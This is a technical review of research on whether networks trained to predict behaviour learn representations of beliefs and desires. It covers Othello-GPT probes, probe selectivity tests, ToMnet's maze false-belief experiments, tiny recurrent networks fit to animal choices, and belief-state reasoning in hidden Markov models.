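# Learning shared representations of human mental states by predicting behaviour

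## The hypothesis and what would count as evidence

Many neural networks learn by prediction. Engineers withhold part of some data, such as the next word of a text or a masked stretch of video, and adjust the network's internal numbers until it predicts the missing part better. This training goal is called a predictive objective. Engineers don't explicitly teach the network about grammar or objects, yet the trained network is often useful for other tasks. After this broad first training (pretraining), a short round of training on narrower data (fine-tuning) can make the same network translate or sort pictures. The usual explanation is that the network has acquired representations, which are patterns in its internal activity that carry information about something and that later computation can use.

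The hypothesis extends that explanation to minds. A mental state is what a person believes, wants, intends or feels at a given time, unlike lasting traits such as age or personality. Mental states cause much of what people do and say, so a network that learns to predict people well may come to represent their mental states, even without labels for them. These representations may be general enough to use for other tasks and other people. The network would then have part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. Whether the network has beliefs or feelings of its own is a separate question.

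The answer matters in practice because an assistant can explain a contract better if it can track what the user already knows and what she wants. *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar reason for studying the question. Auditors would also like to know what a model infers about its users, since its output may not state those inferences. But anyone who can extract them can also use them to build profiles of users, accurate or not. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists content moderation, deception detection and therapeutic chatbots as areas where misreading an emotion does harm.

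### Why prediction might be enough

The argument starts from the fact that data have causes which the data do not show, and that knowing the cause improves the prediction. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave a toy version for language models, the networks behind chatbots. Imagine an encyclopedia by three kinds of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author and no byline. As a whole the encyclopedia is a mess, but a reader who can tell which kind of author wrote an article has a good idea of what may come next in it. If $a$ is the type of author and $x_{1:t}$ the article so far, then

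$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_a p(x_{t+1}\mid a,\,x_{1:t})\;p(a\mid x_{1:t}).$$

Training scores only the left-hand side. But it is hard to get the left-hand side right without something that does the work of the last factor, the probability of each author type given the text so far. (Theorists call a predictor's probability distribution over a hidden state a belief state. It is not the same thing as a belief held by the author.)

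Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each. A linear classifier could recover the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity early in an article. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. He also cited a similar result from real text, which is messier. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaint. Andreas concluded from cases like these that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that those representations affect what the models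 write next.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) has since put the argument in mathematical form. It shows that if discrete hidden concepts generate the text, then under mild conditions next-word prediction yields representations close to the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text, up to a linear transformation. It is less clear whether somebody's belief about where she left her keys is the sort of discrete concept the theorem covers.

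Psychologists have tested a version of the hypothesis in people. In nine experiments with 1,439 participants, *Transition Dynamics Shape Mental State Concepts* (2023) found that people who saw one mental state often follow another came to judge the two states as similar. Neural networks that learned to predict real sequences of mental states ended up with the same conceptual dimensions people use. However, the networks predicted mental states from other mental states, so they didn't have to do the hard step of inferring states from behaviour.

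### Othello-GPT

A board game provides a cleaner test, because anyone can work out the hidden cause exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and had to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% before training. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02%, which shows that the network had not simply memorised the games.

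The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that recover some property from a network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it processes an input). Here the property was whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. At the best layer, a probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Next, the researchers edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and let the network continue its computation. Its predictions then fitted the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors when measured against the legal moves on that board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

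Simple linear probes never got below 20% error, so the more powerful probe was perhaps computing the board itself, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises in its account of the study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this concern in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each square "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, instead of black or white, and a linear probe was then enough to recover the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later tested how many squares could be predicted from a summary of the moves that leaves out disc flips. The summary gave 81% of squares correctly, against 99% for the linear probe. The network's activations therefore contain the effects of the flips in an easily accessible form.

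Later work is less encouraging. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained Othello models many small artificial datasets in which the right answer depended only on the board, and looked at how the models generalised. The models tended to rely on the set of legal next moves, so they gave similar answers for different boards that allowed the same moves. The same researchers trained a network that predicted planetary orbits very well but produced a nonsensical law of gravity when used to predict the forces on the planets. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes the Othello models' reliance on legal moves to next-token training, whose direct effect is to promote features that help predict the next token.

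Different mental states can produce the same behaviour, which is a serious problem for the hypothesis about people. Suppose one woman walks past a café because she dislikes coffee, and another because she wrongly believes it has closed. A network trained to predict only that action can treat the two women alike. Their behaviour differs later, when somebody tells them the café is open. Training on prediction will reward the network for distinguishing them only if the data contain enough such moments.

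### Why people are harder than boards

With Othello, the researchers could check their probe's prediction for every square against the actual board. This isn't possible with people. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that real behavioural datasets contain no true labels for beliefs or desires, so researchers must first show that a method works on simulated agents. Desires are easier to infer than beliefs because behaviour reveals them more clearly. For example, the places that someone chooses to visit give a fair idea of what she wants.

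Researchers therefore use substitutes, which do not agree well with one another. In the emotion study by Li and colleagues, 123 social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions in them from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The language models did somewhat better than the human annotators, but still not well. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports similarly weak agreement for customer-service conversations, about 0.21 on a related measure.

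A model trained on observers' labels inherits the gap between those labels and what speakers report feeling. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested such models against speakers' own reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0 for activation (how calm or stirred up a speaker felt) and about 0.3 for valence (how pleasant the feeling was). The valence score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the speaker was talking about something personally significant. So a network can predict observers' labels very well and still have learned mostly how people appear to others.

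Self-reports don't provide ground truth for mental states either, because people misjudge or hide what they feel and nobody can check from outside. Other labels depend on the experimenters' own interpretation. For *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), two annotators watched video of six dialogues, wrote down what the speakers believed, and discussed their differences until they agreed. The paper used the resulting labels as ground truth. The annotators worked carefully, but they could still both be wrong about what the speakers believed.

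Behaviour also depends on habit, rules, ability and what is available. A commuter who takes the long way round may think the bridge is closed, like the river, or have a child to drop off. A model given her route on the last fifty mornings can predict today's without identifying the reason. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model represents mental states, and even perfect knowledge of behaviour can leave several combinations of belief and desire possible. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* suggests looking for disruptions whose time of announcement is on record, which would partly solve this. A commuter who left home before anyone announced the closure cannot have set out knowing about it, so a model should not predict her initial choice of route as if she had known.

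### Four senses of "shared"

"Shared representation" can refer to four different claims, and each needs its own evidence. One is sharing across tasks, which means that the same internal pattern helps with different tasks, such as predicting what a person will do and answering a question about what she believes. Another is sharing across people, which means that the network represents Ann's mistaken belief in the same way as Ben's. *The representational structure of mental states generalizes across target people* tested whether humans use one conceptual core for everyone, by having participants judge the mental states of themselves, someone close, someone distant and a generic other.

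Sharing across models means that separately trained networks arrive at the same arrangement. Researchers measure this with scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and compares how two networks arrange the same set of inputs. Sharing between models and brains means that a network's arrangement matches one measured with a brain scanner. There is some reason to expect a match. Thornton, Weaverdyck and Tamir (2019), in *The Social Brain Automatically Predicts Others' Future Mental States*, found that when people consider a mental state, the brain's response resembles its response to states likely to follow, so prediction seems to play a part in humans too.

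A representation can easily be shared in one of these ways but not in others. For example, a network could keep a separate code for every person and use all of the codes for every task. Two networks trained on the same novels could also agree closely on a code that is useless outside fiction.

### Five tests on one story

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reviews the leading philosophical theories of what makes an internal state a representation, using Othello-GPT as a worked example. On some theories, the state must carry information about the world; on others, it must help cause the system's behaviour, or its structure must mirror the structure of what it represents. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have arrived at overlapping requirements through practical work. Listed from the weakest requirement to the strongest, a mental state should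 be decodable from the network, decodable selectively, used by the network, transferable to new cases, and common to separately trained systems.

A story from Bortoletto and colleagues can illustrate all five. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The unseen swap makes this a false-belief task, a test in which someone's belief differs from the facts so that the two can be told apart. The statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true in both versions, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap. When she sees it, her belief matches the facts, so that version can't distinguish a representation of her belief from a representation of the milk.

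To test decoding, researchers run many such stories through a language model, record the activations $a$ at the last token (a token is a word or piece of one), and train a probe on them. Bortoletto and colleagues used logistic regression, $\hat z=\sigma(Wa+b)$, where $\hat z$ is the estimated probability that Noor accepts the statement, and $W$ and $b$ are learned in training the probe. If, for example, the probe were right on 92% of stories withheld from its training, where guessing would give 50%, that would show that the activations contain the answer in a simple form, but not that the language model had worked anything out. If every statement named almond milk, a program that only searched for the phrase "does not see" would score 100%. Half of the statements should therefore name oat milk, so that no single phrase reveals the answer.

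Published probes have had this problem. Garg re-examined probes that recover a chat user's age, gender, education and economic status from a model's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy. A classifier that only counted short runs of text in the conversation scored 92 to 98%. The conversations came from role-play in which the "user" had been written to reveal the attribute, so Garg judges that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users.

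A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself, and selectivity is a way to check for this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training the same probe a second time on a control task with arbitrary labels. Each word gets a random part of speech and keeps it throughout, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On an older language model called ELMo, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more powerful probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the more powerful probe learned arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

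For Noor, the experimenter could toss a coin for each setting (café, hospital, garage) and give all the stories in that setting the same random label. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the control probe reaches 60%. Selectivity is then 92 − 60 = 32 points, and memorising settings cannot account for most of the original score. This rules out only the shortcut built into the control, and a probe that detected only whether Noor was looking might still pass. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, therefore goes a little too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. It is better to build the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different problem. The researchers suspected that probes had merely picked up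 a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The equivalent for Noor is to shuffle the labels among stories in which she does not see the swap. A probe that relied on her not looking would score just as well after the shuffle.

Control tasks also assume that the network's representation cannot itself help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found reason to doubt this. One probing method it tested scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which by the usual rule made it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

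Neither decoding nor selectivity shows that the network uses what the probe recovers. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) gives a cautionary example from models that predict board-game moves. Probes recovered the board, but the activation directions that affected the probe's output were almost at right angles to those that affected the model's predictions. The probe and the model seemed to use separate parts of the representation, and training them together did not change that.

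Researchers test whether the model uses a representation by intervening on its activations. In one method, patching, they run the story in which Noor does not see the swap and save the activations at some layer. They then run the story in which she does see it, replace the activations at that layer with the saved ones, and ask which milk Noor thinks is in the pitcher. Without the patch, the right answer is almond. If the patched activations carry her belief, the answer should change to oat. Researchers must also ask which milk is really in the pitcher, and that answer should stay almond. If it changes to oat as well, the patch has pushed the model towards the word "oat" regardless of whether the question is about Noor's belief. The location of the patch also matters, because replacing early activations at the words "does not see" amounts to editing the text. Suppose, in another invented example,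 that a patch in a late layer changes the answer about Noor in 70 stories out of 100 and the answer about the milk in 3. That would be good evidence that the model uses something that tracks her belief separately from the facts, at least in stories built like this one.

Steering is a less precise intervention. Researchers average the difference in activations between two sets of contrasting examples and add that average to the model's activations as it runs. Bortoletto and colleagues steered language models this way, without training any probe, and significantly improved their performance on several theory-of-mind tasks. The improvement shows that steering affects the answers, but it could do so through a general effect, such as making the model attend more closely to the question. A steering experiment therefore needs comparison tasks that don't involve beliefs.

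Probes that rely on shortcuts tend to fail when they are tested on new material. The probe trained on milk should work, without retraining, on a story about keys that someone has moved, on a belief that shows only in what a character does, and on a different character in the same scene. If the invented 92% accuracy fell to 55% on the keys story, the probe had found something specific to milk stories. Garg's audit includes a case where a transfer test ruled out a wording shortcut. Probes for whether a statement is true looked unimpressive on comparisons of numbers, because the wording alone was enough to get 97 to 99% of the answers right. When tested on Spanish–English translations after training on numbers, a wording-only classifier fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. A similar result for a mental-state probe, on people and situations far from its training data, would be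 much stronger evidence than another high score on the original stories. But a probe can transfer even if the network doesn't use the information the probe recovers, so the interventions have to transfer too.

If separately trained systems learn similar representations, the result is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned highly similar board features. This is persuasive because the features can be checked against the actual board. Agreement about mental states is easier to misinterpret, because two models trained on the same web pages may have learned the same shortcut. They would then agree perfectly about Noor while representing nothing about her. Agreement therefore strengthens the evidence only for a representation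 that has already passed the other four tests. A match with brain scans needs the same caution, since a reader's brain and a language model both respond to the words on the page. The comparison has to use stories in which the belief changes but the wording stays nearly the same.

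## Small networks trained only to predict behaviour

Simulated agents produce no text, so a network that observes them cannot rely on wording the way it could with the stories about Noor. The people who built the agents can also look up each agent's goal and what it could see.

### ToMnet

Much of this work builds on ToMnet, a network that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). ToMnet observes agents and predicts what they will do. Each agent is a small program that moves through an 11-by-11 grid maze with walls and four coloured objects. At each step it goes up, down, left or right, or stays still. In most experiments it earns a reward for reaching one particular object, and reaching any of the four ends the episode. ToMnet receives the full map and every move, but no information about the agent's rewards or how its program works.

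ToMnet is trained on many different agents. For each one, it receives a few past episodes and the start of a new episode, and it must predict the rest. The network has to learn to adapt its predictions quickly to a new agent, which engineers call meta-learning. Memorising one agent's habits would not help much, since the next agent may have a different favourite object.

The model has three parts. The character network takes the past episodes, turns each episode $\tau_j$ into a list of numbers (an embedding), and adds these lists to get the character embedding, $e_{\text{char}}=\sum_j f(\tau_j)$. The mental-state network takes the current episode so far and the character embedding, and produces $e_{\text{mental}}=g(\tau_{0:t-1},\,e_{\text{char}})$. The prediction network takes both embeddings and the current state of the maze, $x_t$. It outputs a probability for each possible next move, a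 probability that the agent will end up at each object, and a map of the squares the agent is likely to visit.

All three parts train together. For the agent's actual next move $a_t$, the error is

$$-\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid x_t,\,e_{\text{char}},\,e_{\text{mental}}).$$

This is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the network gave a higher probability to what the agent did. The other two predictions have similar error terms. The objective has no term for beliefs or desires, and "mental-state network" is only the designers' name for the part that processes the current episode.

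The simplest agents moved at random, each with its own fixed odds of taking each action. ToMnet's predictions for them came close to exact Bayesian inference from the moves it had observed, which is the same kind of calculation as guessing the author type in Andreas's encyclopedia. The next agents could see the whole maze and planned the best route to a favourite object. An embedding of just two numbers was enough to represent each of them. Agents with the same favourite ended up in the same region of the plane even when ToMnet trained on next moves alone, so a simple analogue of desire emerged from prediction without labels.

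ToMnet's character embedding was harder to interpret when the agents were controlled by neural networks. Some of these agents were blind, some saw a 5-by-5-square window but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of them and predicted the behaviour of 120 others. It needed a larger embedding, of eight numbers, and the researchers could find no structure in it. They then added an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the embedding could carry. After that, two of the eight dimensions tracked the kind of agent, two tracked its favourite object, and four went unused. The embedding also split the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following walls on the right and one that followed walls on the left.

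Accurate prediction was therefore not enough to make the embedding easy to read, although a probe might still have recovered the favourite object from the untidy embedding. Favourites also never change in this world, so they are closer to lasting traits than to mental states. If ToMnet represents anything like a belief, that representation should be in the mental-state embedding. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured each embedding's contribution by removing it, and by shuffling embeddings so that the prediction network received another agent's. The errors below are for agents that ToMnet had not trained on.

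| Version of ToMnet | Error on next move | Error on object reached |
|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Character embedding only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Mental-state embedding only | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 |
| Both, mental-state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 |

Shuffling, a crude form of intervention, shows that the prediction network uses both embeddings. But the mental-state embedding adds little to the character embedding when predicting which object the agent will reach. The experiment also doesn't show what the mental-state embedding contains. With 3,872 numbers, it has plenty of room for a plain record of where the agent has been.

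### The false-belief test in a maze

To study false beliefs, the researchers let agents be wrong about the maze. An agent now had to reach a star before going to its favourite object. When it stepped on the star, there was a one in ten chance that the four objects would instantly change places. If this happened outside the agent's window, the agent kept heading for the place where the object had been. The set-up copies the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which Sally puts something away and leaves, somebody moves it, and the child has to say where Sally thinks it is. ToMnet had the whole map, including every swap, so it had to predict the behaviour of an agent with less information than it had.

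In a staged version, the agent saw its favourite blue object and walked away from it to the star, and then a swap took place. If the object's old position was still within the agent's window, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards it. If the old position was out of sight, the swap did not affect the agent's next move. ToMnet predicted both patterns. When the researchers compared its predictions with and without a swap in randomly generated mazes, it again predicted a strong reaction to nearby swaps and a weak reaction to distant ones. It also correctly predicted that agents would change course later. However, it did not learn a sharp cut-off at the edge of the window, and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

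Even a ToMnet trained without any swaps made predictions with the same overall pattern. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that an ability to represent other agents' beliefs can arise simply from observing competent agents whose view is limited.

A more modest explanation is that the network has learned to give distant objects less weight, because nearby objects usually affect an agent's next move more. Such a network would predict little reaction to a distant swap, and the rule would also explain the soft boundary. But the rule can't be the same for every agent. When the researchers mixed agents with windows of different sizes, ToMnet estimated from past behaviour roughly how far each one could see and adjusted its predictions. A better test would separate distance from visibility, for instance by using agents that see only what is in front of them, so that an object just behind an agent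 would be close but out of sight.

ToMnet made all these predictions without any belief labels, but it could not output what an agent believed. The researchers therefore added an output to the agents that gave the probability that each object was on each of the 121 squares, or missing, and trained ToMnet to predict that output from the agents' behaviour. It learned that agents with smaller windows are more likely to have false beliefs, though again with a soft boundary. The added output came from the same network that chose the agents' moves, but did not affect those moves. The researchers also acknowledged that nobody has such direct access to other people's beliefs, and that no system could predict somebody's beliefs about every aspect of the world.

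*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes two successors to ToMnet that keep its three-part design. ToMnet+ infers a social network from how agents interact with their targets. Trait-ToM replaces the embedding with "fast weights", connection strengths that the system sets anew for each agent. The review also credits ToMnet with understanding its own mental state, but none of the 2018 experiments tested this.

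### Using one's own beliefs as labels

Rabinowitz and colleagues suggested that an observer could get around the shortage of labels by using the access it has, to some extent, to its own mental states. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues tried this in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024). One part of their system searched an 11-by-11 maze for a target that it could detect only within a 5-by-5 window, and kept an explicit probability for each place where the target might be. A second part, the observer, then trained on recordings of these searches, with the probabilities as belief labels.

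The researchers compared two versions of the observing part. Both learned to predict the agent's target, next move and next position from up to five past steps. One also learned to predict the agent's belief. Each maze contained three decoys identical to the target, so picking an object at random would be right 25% of the time. The training sets ranged from 5 to 300 mazes, with 30 searches in each.

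Learning about beliefs improved the prediction of intentions, but on the whole not by much. The best overall result came from the belief-trained version with 300 mazes, which predicted 72.43% of targets correctly. The largest gain across the whole test set came with 25 mazes, or 750 searches, where the belief-trained version scored 69.45% and the version without belief training scored 67.57%. The advantage shrank with many mazes, and with very few the results varied too much to tell the versions apart.

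The gain was larger when the observed agent could not yet see its target and had to rely on its beliefs. In those cases, with 15 mazes, the belief-trained version got 58.17% right and the other 51.11%. The biggest difference came when decoys lay in line with the target, so that an agent heading for the target also appeared to be heading for them. With 120 mazes, the belief-trained version got 56.67% right and the other 43.83%. But in two of the comparisons that separated visible from hidden targets, belief training lowered accuracy by one to two points.

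Bianco and colleagues also tested the observer on agents unlike itself. Some planned less thoroughly, and others moved at between 0.75 and 1.25 times the original speed. Accuracy fell for the weakest planners and for slow agents, but belief training still helped in most conditions. This is some evidence that the observer uses shared representations across agents, though every agent was looking for the same kind of thing.

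The researchers attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that an extra task discourages a network from memorising its training data. If so, the content of the beliefs may matter less than having a second, related task. The study compared the belief-trained network only with one that had no second task. A third network, trained to predict something like the agent's distance from the nearest wall, would show whether predicting beliefs in particular helps. The larger gains for hidden targets suggest that it does, but in the decoy results the gain was slightly larger when the target was visible. The researchers also liken the rise and fall of the benefit to the development of theory of mind from infancy to old age, but a training curve is weak evidence for that comparison.

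### Networks with one to four units

The agents so far were all artificial. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks on the choices of monkeys, rats, mice and people, and made the networks small enough to understand completely. These networks are at the opposite extreme from Centaur, a large language model trained on psychology experiments.

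In one of the tasks, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at some point the odds switch without warning. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one trial to the next, receives the monkey's last choice and its outcome and predicts the next choice. The network has between one and four units, and each unit holds one number that changes from trial to trial. These numbers are the network's only memory of past trials. Each animal has its own network.

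Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 classical models from psychology. Most of these use reinforcement learning, in which an animal keeps a running estimate of how good each option is. Others use Bayesian inference, in which the animal works out how likely it is that the odds have switched. Across all the animal datasets, the networks predicted choices on withheld trials better than any classical model with the same number of changing variables. Networks with two units were enough for the monkeys and rats, while the most complicated animal task, performed by mice, required four. The networks also predicted choices better than an ideal Bayesian observer with full knowledge of the task, so the animals were not choosing optimally.

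The comparison matches networks and classical models by number of variables, but a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while a classical model has 2 to 10. To test for overfitting, the researchers generated choices from known classical models and fitted networks to them. The best networks predicted about as well as the true model and had the same number of variables. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvements on real data were modest. The networks also needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal before they did better than the classical models.

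With only one unit, the whole strategy fits in a single plot. The current preference between options $A_1$ and $A_2$ is

$$L(t)=\log\frac{P_t(A_1)}{P_t(A_2)}.$$

At $L=0$ the monkey is indifferent, and at $L=2$ it is about seven times as likely to choose $A_1$ as $A_2$. After each trial the preference changes by $\Delta L(t)=L(t+1)-L(t)$. The researchers plotted this change against the current preference, with one curve for each combination of choice and outcome. A point where a curve crosses zero is a fixed point. If the curve slopes gently downward there, the monkey's preference would settle at that point if the same choice and outcome kept recurring.

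These plots show which classical model an animal resembles. In the Bayesian model, exactly one option is good at any time, so failing to get a reward from $A_1$ is equivalent to getting one from $A_2$, and the two curves coincide. In the reinforcement-learning model, unrewarded choices only pull the preference back towards indifference. The network for one monkey looked much more like reinforcement learning, but it also had features missing from every classical model tested. For example, its curves bent, which means the monkey's speed of learning depended on how strong its preference already was.

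A network with two units has to be plotted as a map instead of a single line, with arrows that show how the two units' values change after each outcome. For one monkey, the value of an option that had just given no reward drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas the usual models of forgetting assume that it drifts towards zero. When the researchers added this rule to a standard reinforcement-learning model, the revised model outperformed the one with ordinary forgetting and nearly matched the two-unit network. This supports the finding, because the rule also works outside the network in which they found it.

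Such a variable carries over only partly to other individuals or tasks. Each network is specific to one subject and one task, so its units don't carry over, but similar patterns can appear in different networks. Some patterns recurred across animals, while others appeared in only one. The best example of a recurring pattern comes from a task in which each choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other. When a choice led to the less usual place and the animal was rewarded there, several rats and mice became indifferent between the two choices, whereas the classical models predicted a stronger preference for one of them. The same pattern appeared more weakly in a variant of the task where the links between choices and places could also reverse. Animals that showed it more strongly also did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.62.

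A technique that reduces the data needed from each individual gives further evidence that individuals have something in common. The researchers trained one large "teacher" network on all the subjects together, with an embedding for each, and then trained a tiny network for each individual to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For a representative mouse, this cut the number of trials needed to beat the best classical model from 3,000 to 350. It also made the method practical for people in three larger datasets, who had each completed only 150 to 200 trials. The best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, although networks with 2 to 4 units still beat classical models of equal size.

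The number $L$ is a preference between actions, and it isn't obvious which mental state it corresponds to. By design, the monkey's desire for the reward presumably stays nearly constant, so changes in $L$ should mostly reflect what the monkey expects from each option. But $L$ also reflects habits, such as repeating the last choice or favouring one side. In everyday life, desire and expectation change at the same time, and a single number for preference could not distinguish between them.

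### Giving beliefs and desires separate channels

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* builds that separation into the network. According to the paper, ToMnet-style embeddings may mix information about beliefs and desires so that the two can't be separated. A planner can use such an embedding to predict that people with a certain history tend to visit a certain café. But if the planner wants to know where they would go if they thought the café was closed, there is no obvious part of the embedding to change.

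The researchers tested their alternative on simulated pedestrians. The simulated world has 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each agent has stable preferences and a list of places it believes are open. All the places are in fact open, so any belief that a place is closed is false. The agent picks a category, then a place within it that it believes is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route.

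The network estimates the agent's desires from ten past journeys. It estimates beliefs by comparing those journeys with five recent ones, since an agent that has stopped going to a favourite place may think it is closed. The last stage predicts the destination as

$$\hat g = F(\hat\pi,\,\hat b,\,z_\tau),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the estimated preference for each place, $\hat b$ is the estimated probability that the agent believes each place is open, and $z_\tau$ summarises the current journey so far. Everything that the network has learned from past journeys must pass through $\hat\pi$ and $\hat b$. A researcher can therefore change one entry in $\hat b$ and read off the new prediction. The price is that training requires the true beliefs and desires of every agent.

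The effect on accuracy is unclear. In the main experiment, the researchers tested the networks on new agents with combinations of false beliefs that had not occurred in training. Given a complete journey, the structured network identified 55.9% of destinations, compared with 44.9% for a network with the same labels but no bottleneck and 41.5% for one with neither. However, in a follow-up with five training runs per model, the version without the bottleneck averaged 25.3% on the ordinary test set and the structured network 19.6%. The two were about equal when false beliefs were common. The researchers therefore claim only that the structured network is competitive, and say its real advantage is the ability to edit beliefs and desires.

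Editing worked well for desires. Halfway through a journey, the researchers replaced an agent's estimated preferences with an artificial profile in which the agent wanted only one category. This raised the predicted probability of that category by about 34 percentage points on average. Editing beliefs had a much smaller effect. Marking the agent's destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by 1.5 percentage points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. When the researchers accounted for the fact that many journeys came from the same agent, only the result for new agents remained clearly significant. In a stricter test, they gave the simulated agent the same edited beliefs or desires and recorded where it went. The network's top prediction was correct in only 6 to 22% of cases, although the agent's destination was among the network's top five predictions in 33 to 47%.

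The network's belief estimates were poor. It got 76.1% of the open-or-closed entries right, but always answering "open" would get about 85%, because false beliefs were rare. The network scored 33% on F1, a more informative measure that combines the share of "closed" answers that are correct with the share of closed entries the network finds. Always answering "open" scores zero on this measure, as the researchers note, but always answering "closed" would score about 24%. The researchers attribute the low score largely to the rarity of false beliefs, since it rose from about 39% to 52% in a version of the world where such beliefs were common. But always answering "closed" would score about 46% in that version, so much of the rise comes from the change in the world rather than better inference.

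These labels do not show that behaviour alone would have been enough to identify the agents' beliefs and desires. The paper does not claim this, and there is a proof that an agent's behaviour does not uniquely determine its goals.

Two further results are relevant to whether a network trained on prediction would learn to represent beliefs without labels. When the researchers removed the belief channel, the accuracy of the predicted destinations changed by less than one percentage point. Ignoring beliefs reduces accuracy very little when agents are seldom wrong. As the full network trained, its F1 score for false beliefs peaked at about 40% and then fell to 33%. The researchers attribute the fall to the growing influence of the destination objective, though overfitting to the 15 training agents could also have contributed.

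## Transformers trained on simulated interacting agents

When a simulated agent has only a few hidden states and moves between them with known probabilities, researchers can calculate what an ideal observer should conclude about the agent's state after each action. They can then check whether those conclusions are represented in the activations of a network trained only to predict the actions.

### Why a good predictor needs a belief state

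Suppose Ann is always either calm or angry, and an observer sees only whether she is polite or rude. She is rude with probability 0.1 when calm and 0.6 when angry. Between one act and the next, she keeps her mood with probability 0.9. At first the observer has no idea which mood she is in, so each has probability 0.5. Then Ann is rude. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she was angry is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.1}=0.857.$$

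Her mood may change before she acts again, so the probability that she is angry at the next step is 0.857 × 0.9 + 0.143 × 0.1 = 0.786. The probability that she will be rude at that step is 0.786 × 0.6 + 0.214 × 0.1 = 0.493, up from 0.35 at the start.

The two probabilities, 0.214 for calm and 0.786 for angry, are the observer's belief state. They contain everything in Ann's past that helps to predict her future. Cruder summaries lose some of this information. An observer who only counted rude acts would treat "rude, then polite" and "polite, then rude" alike, but the chance that Ann is rude next is 0.398 in the first case and 0.454 in the second. Remembering only her last act isn't enough either, because the chance is 0.533 after two rude acts but 0.454 after "polite, then rude". A network that predicts Ann as well as possible must therefore contain this belief state or something equivalent.

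Ann is an example of a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state changes at random and affects what an observer can see. The same update works for any number of hidden states:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

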